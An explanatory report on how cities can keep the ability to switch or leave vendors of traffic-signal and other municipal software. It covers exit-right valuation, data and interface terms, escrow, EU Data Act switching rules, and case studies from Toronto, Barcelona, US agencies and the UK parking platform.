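Suppose new traffic-signal software has a 70% chance of suiting a city, which would then gain 0.5 million over the life of the contract. There is a 30% chance that it proves unsuitable, and being stuck with it would cost the city 1 million. If the city can't leave, it gains 0.05 million on average, so the software looks only just worth buying. If it can leave at no cost as soon as it discovers the problem, the average gain rises to 0.35 million. The right to leave is therefore worth 0.3 million to a city that cares only about the average result.

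That is an upper limit, because a real city may notice the problem late and will have to pay something to leave. A fuller estimate is

W = p × d × (L − x)

where p is the chance that the system proves unsuitable, d is the chance that the city finds out in time and acts, L is the loss from being stuck, and x is the cost of leaving. If d is 80% and leaving costs 0.25 million, the exit right is worth 0.18 million. The city should turn it down if the vendor wants 0.25 million for it.

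An exit right is also worth little when the system is very likely to work. If ten similar cities already use the software and are satisfied with it, p might be 5%, and the right would be worth at most 0.05 million. The right is worth nothing if nobody checks whether the system works, or if every alternative is even worse.

Vendors can have legitimate reasons to charge a city for the right to leave a contract early. A company that spends 1 million on installing sensors and expects to recover it over five years takes a risk if the city can leave after one. But a small town may sensibly pay more for that right than it would lose on average without it, as households do for insurance, if losing 1 million would force it to close its library.

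### Data and interfaces

Contract terms and technical standards lower different parts of the cost of switching suppliers, so a city often needs several of them. If switching to a rival would cost a city 1.5 million and save it only 1 million, a clause that cut the cost by 0.3 million would still leave the city locked in, because switching would cost 1.2 million.

A right to get data back in a usable format makes records easier to move. The contract has to name the format, because a vendor could otherwise hand over ten years of traffic counts as scanned pages. It should also cover the notes that explain the data, since traffic counts are useless if nobody knows where the detectors were. A city can check that the data is usable by asking for a full export every year and loading it into another program.

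Even good data won't help a city that can't use it. According to the National Academies, about 1,000 of North Carolina's traffic signals are connected to a central system and can produce detailed data, but the state's transport department is still working out how to interpret it and use it in daily operations.

Open interfaces are published rules that let equipment from different makers exchange data and commands. They lower the hardware cost of changing vendors, because the new vendor's software can control the existing roadside signal controllers. But a maker can follow the published rules for basic functions and keep the most useful functions in private extensions. A rival's software might then change how long lights stay green but be unable to give buses priority. To check for this before buying, a city could ask a second vendor to operate one of the controllers.

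### Terms for leaving

An exit plan sets out who does what when a contract ends, such as handing over passwords, training the new vendor and keeping the service running in the meantime. It mainly limits disruption. San Diego's second streetlight contract, for example, required Ubicquia to remove its own equipment. But an exit plan relies on a company that is losing a customer and has little reason to send its best engineers. Holding back part of the last year's fee until the replacement works would give the company more reason to send them.

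Short contracts lower exit fees, and staged contracts let a city test a system before committing to it fully. For example, a city could equip ten junctions first and another hundred only if the first ten work well. A one-year contract achieves little if the hardware and data still tie the city to its vendor, because officials will renew it every year.

A trial can also be too easy to pass if a department hasn't decided what it needs, because it can hardly tell whether the pilot has failed. The National Academies reported that, in a survey of American state transport departments about signal-monitoring tools, 37% had started with a pilot project but only 14% had assessed their needs first.

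The joint guidance of December 2025 recommends that operators have the right to disable AI features. A city that objects to one function can then stop using it without paying to replace the whole product. San Diego did not have this choice with its plate readers and cameras. The vendor can make the right useless by removing the older control method in an update, because nothing would then run the pumps when the operator switched the AI off. The contract therefore also has to require the vendor to keep the older method available.

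### Running the system without its vendor

Source code escrow protects a city if its vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The vendor deposits the program's code with a third party, which releases it to the city in either case. The city can then pay someone else to maintain the software, so it has time to choose a replacement.

The escrow deposit may be out of date, or lack the passwords, settings and trained models that the program needs. A city can guard against this by paying the escrow agent to build a working copy from the deposit each year. Escrow also doesn't protect the city from a vendor that stays in business but doubles its price, unless the contract lists such an increase as a reason to release the deposit.

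Software that can run without the vendor's cloud gives the city more time to change systems, because the vendor can't stop the service by closing an account. This protection can fail if the local copy has to contact the vendor every month to renew its licence. The simplest check is to disconnect the software for more than a month and see whether it keeps working, much as Ruter isolated its buses by taking them inside a mountain. However, the city then has to maintain the servers and install security updates itself.

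In-house staff lower the cost of retraining and make it more likely that the city notices a bad system in time, but they are often scarce. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, a National Academies report, says that more than a quarter of the agencies in a survey of adaptive-signal users had five or fewer people operating their signals. Staff who only communicate with the vendor won't help much with a replacement, so some staff need to configure and test the system themselves.

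### What the EU Data Act requires

European law now gives customers of cloud services several of these protections. The switching rules in the EU's Data Act have applied since 12 September 2025. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework* explains that a provider's contract must:

- let the customer start switching with no more than two months' notice;
- complete the move within 30 days after the notice ends, while the provider helps and keeps the service running;
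- list all the data that the customer can take away;
- leave at least another 30 days to retrieve the data, and then guarantee its deletion.

The customer can move to another provider or to its own servers. Providers must remove obstacles to leaving, including obstacles to separating one service from a bundle. If a provider can show that completing the switch in 30 days is technically unfeasible, the Act allows it up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once.

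These limits bind the provider but don't speed up the city's own work. The National Academies found that installing adaptive signals took about 18 months on average after funding arrived. A city would therefore need to have most of its new system ready before giving notice, and to run the old and new systems together for a while.

According to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026), cloud providers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for taking their data out, from 12 January 2027. Until then, they can recover only costs directly linked to the switch. After that date, they can still charge for the service itself and for transferring data while a customer uses two providers in parallel. The city must still pay its own migration costs.

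The ban saves more money for cities with more data. If a provider charges 0.08 per gigabyte, moving 50 terabytes of traffic records would cost 4,000, which hardly matters to a city with a switching cost of 1.5 million. Moving 5,000 terabytes of camera footage would cost 400,000, so abolishing the fee could decide whether a city changes its video platform.

Many city systems fall outside these rules, because software on a city's own servers or in a roadside controller isn't a cloud service. According to Mondaq, it can be unclear whether the Act applies even to complex software delivered over the internet, such as industry-specific planning tools. Signal-control software could raise the same doubt. The Act also partially exempts services built specially for one customer, which may well describe a city brain.

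### Changes to the Data Act

The European Commission proposed temporary relief from some cloud-switching duties on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. The relief was part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the proposal can't become law until they and the European Parliament agree on a text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the position to cause debate and criticises it for weakening data protection. A dispute about privacy could therefore delay the changes to cloud switching.

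National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes an earlier compromise text. Under that text, most switching duties would not apply to contracts signed by 12 September 2025 for standard services that the provider has largely adapted to a particular customer, or for services from small or fairly small companies. Neither exemption would cover basic cloud infrastructure, and the limits on switching fees would still apply to both kinds of service.

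City software often fits one of these descriptions. If the exemptions become law, a city that signed a ten-year contract for adapted software in 2024 might not get the full right to switch until 2034, while one that signed in October 2025 would already have it.

The same text would state that providers may charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. If a city has three years left at 1 million a year and the penalty is 40% of the remaining fees, it owes 1.2 million to leave, even though the switch itself is free. A city should therefore negotiate the penalty before it signs.

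### The EU's model clauses for buying AI

Public buyers in Europe can also use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses turn the AI Act's requirements, such as technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, into duties the supplier owes the buyer. They also cover each side's rights to the data sets.

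The clauses are voluntary, but a city can use them to require human oversight now, before Article 14 applies to its signals in December 2027 at the earliest. If the vendor agrees, the city can also add them to a contract for an older controller that may not count as AI.

The clauses leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a city could attach every clause and still face a large exit fee. A free service may bypass the clauses, because the city may never go through a formal purchasing process.

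### Adaptive signals that agencies switched off

A fair number of cities have switched off their adaptive traffic signals, which is evidence that cities can leave automated control. *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report* (Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues, 2018) describes four American pilot deployments from a federal research programme that ran from 1992 to 2002. All the sites eventually abandoned their systems after federal support ended. The agencies found the systems hard to install and couldn't maintain them with the staff they had.

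The adaptive systems cost about $100,000 per junction, while retiming a junction by hand costs $2,500 to $3,500. The same money would pay for about 30 retimings, enough to retime a junction every three years for nearly a century.

The best count of later departures comes from the National Academies survey, which dates from about 2010. Of 45 agencies, 38 were still running adaptive signals, one had considered them and declined, and one had removed them after a trial because they couldn't communicate properly with the roadside controllers. Five others had shut theirs down and gave these reasons:

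| Agency | Why it stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | Badly placed detectors and other operational problems |
| 2 | Budget cuts, staff reassignments, and building works that removed many detectors |
| 3 | Operational problems, so it converted most of the signals to conventional control |
| 4 | The system didn't work with the signals that control entry to motorways |
| 5 | No benefits, and faults in the hardware and software |

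Six of the 44 agencies that had installed adaptive signals, about 14%, had given up most or all of them. The true share may be higher, because an agency that gave them up years ago has less reason to answer a survey about them.

The 38 that continued weren't necessarily locked in. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, about four in five users were satisfied, and 71% thought adaptive signals outperformed conventional ones. Most had added junctions since the first installation, which a reluctant customer would be unlikely to do.

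Switching off adaptive control is also easier than leaving a vendor, because an agency can usually go back to stored timetables and keep the rest of the system. These cases are good evidence that agencies had a workable substitute, but weaker evidence that they could have replaced the whole system.

Agencies can also stop using adaptive control without announcing it. In a 2015 survey of American agencies, Radin and colleagues found that 73% of the 59 adopters regularly ran at least four-fifths of their equipped junctions adaptively, but 12% ran fewer than two-fifths that way. Only 17% of the agencies contacted replied. Nearly two-thirds of the adopters had installed their latest system in 2014 or 2015, so the survey doesn't show how easily a city can give up a system after ten years.

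Federal officials thought agencies were abandoning adaptive signals because they hadn't understood the cost and labour before buying. The officials produced a structured process for working out what an agency needed, and required agencies to follow it when buying with federal money. This may prevent some bad purchases, which is usually cheaper than getting out of them later.

### Toronto's slow replacement

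Toronto replaced its traffic signal system. It began using SCOOT in 1992 and eventually ran about 400 junctions on it. According to the City of Toronto's *Types of traffic signal systems*, some of the technology was obsolete by about 2017 and the system had become expensive to run. The city tried SCATS from 2018 to 2019 and has been extending it since 2020. By the city's count, SCATS had reached 187 signals by 2025, with another 58 due by the end of 2026.

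In a 2013 report, the City of Toronto already described SCOOT as at the end of its useful life and in need of upgrading or replacement. The general rollout came seven years later. The city may have been locked in for some of that time, or it may have had more urgent things to spend money on. The new signals cost $55,000 per location, according to CP24 (2026), so reaching the city's goal of 300 locations would cost about $16.5 million.

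Toronto bought its traffic signal control in stages, starting with trials of systems from two suppliers. A 2020 city report concluded that only SCATS had succeeded. The trials kept the city from rolling out the other product, but they also left it with only one approved system for future expansion. If the price of SCATS rises, the city will need to find and test another system.

Toronto could move one road at a time because it also runs a conventional system that sends each junction a stored timing plan. A city without such a system might have to replace the control at hundreds of junctions at once, which would be riskier and harder to pay for.

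### Barcelona's open-source policy

Under Mayor Ada Colau, who took office in 2015, Barcelona tried to change how it bought software. The city favoured open standards, public ownership of data, and open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. In 2017 it announced plans to spend 70% of its software budget on open source by spring 2019 and to hire 65 developers. Francesca Bria, then the city's chief technology officer, told Wired in 2018 that a large contract with Vodafone now required the company to give the city machine-readable data every month, which it had not done before.

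Some of Barcelona's software has lasted. Sentilo, a platform started in 2012, sits between the city's sensors and the programs that use their readings. Every sensor sends its data through the same published interface, so the city can replace one maker's noise meters with another's without rewriting the program that draws the noise map. Decidim, the city's platform for public consultations, has spread to other cities, including Helsinki and New York.

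These are successes, but neither platform replaced a vendor's control system. A city can operate for a week without the measurements Sentilo collects or the opinions Decidim collects. The 70% target is also a poor measure of whether a city can leave its vendors, because a city could meet it and still be unable to replace the one program that runs its signals. The Vodafone clause is probably easier for other cities to copy, since it requires a good negotiator rather than 65 developers.

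### The National Parking Platform

Allan explains in *The National Parking Platform* that British councils have tended to sign contracts with different parking apps, so drivers need different ones from town to town. The platform connects several apps to each participating car park, so drivers can choose which one to pay with. In May 2025 the government announced that the British Parking Association, an industry body, would take over the platform at no cost to the taxpayer (Department for Transport, *Government teams with parking giants*, 2025).

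The platform makes it easier for both councils and drivers to change apps. A council that loses one app still has the others, and a driver who dislikes an app's fees can use another in the same car park. Highways Magazine reports that the long-term aim is to move away from companies competing for individual council contracts.

The National Parking Platform is growing, though most councils have yet to join. It had 13 local authorities in January 2026 (Moran, *Three more councils join National Parking Platform*, 2026). In February, Tower Hamlets became the first London borough to join and promised drivers that they would not be "locked into a single system" (Tower Hamlets Council, *Tower Hamlets becomes first London borough to join the National Parking Platform*, 2026). Birmingham has also joined, and Watford followed in September (Watford Borough Council, 2026).

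Savings for councils are less certain. The parking app company JustPark says the platform reduces the need for costly procurement, but the company has an interest in more councils joining. With fewer procurements, councils also compare prices less often.

Councils may also become dependent on the platform instead of on one app. If every app connects through it, a single fault could stop them all, and a council that wanted to leave would have to arrange its own connection to each app. Councils will find out how dependent they are when the platform raises its charges or one of them tries to leave.

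### What replaceability costs

A single vendor can be cheaper and safer than several, because it tests its parts together and can't blame another company when they fail. Combining systems is hard, as agencies found when their adaptive signals didn't work with their controllers or motorway signals. Suppose one vendor charges 1 million a year to run a city's signals, while separate parts with open interfaces cost 1.05 million. Over five years, the city would pay 0.25 million more to stay flexible. If the exit right is worth 0.18 million, as in the earlier example, the city should choose the single vendor.

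A city that relies on one vendor can still ask for yearly data exports, which cost little. It should also keep safety equipment such as conflict monitors separate from the controller.

Open standards can lock a city in too. If 500 roadside boxes follow a standard that has no way to report waiting pedestrians, the city can change vendors easily, but its signals can't count pedestrians until a committee revises the standard or someone replaces the boxes. Depending on a standard is still usually better than depending on one company, because several vendors compete on price. The city can also let vendors add functions that the standard lacks, provided they publish how these work.

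A city that writes its own software avoids depending on a vendor but may come to depend on a few employees. Los Angeles built its own adaptive system, which ran about 3,000 of the city's 4,300 traffic signals at the time of the National Academies survey. Radin and colleagues note that the city developed the system only for its own use, so it couldn't hire engineers who had learned it elsewhere.

If only one engineer understands such a system and has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the city has about a 65% chance of losing that engineer within ten years. If three engineers understand it equally well, leave independently, and the city replaces and trains anyone who leaves, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1%. Two extra salaries may cost more than a vendor would have charged, and the departures may not be independent, since one company could hire all three.
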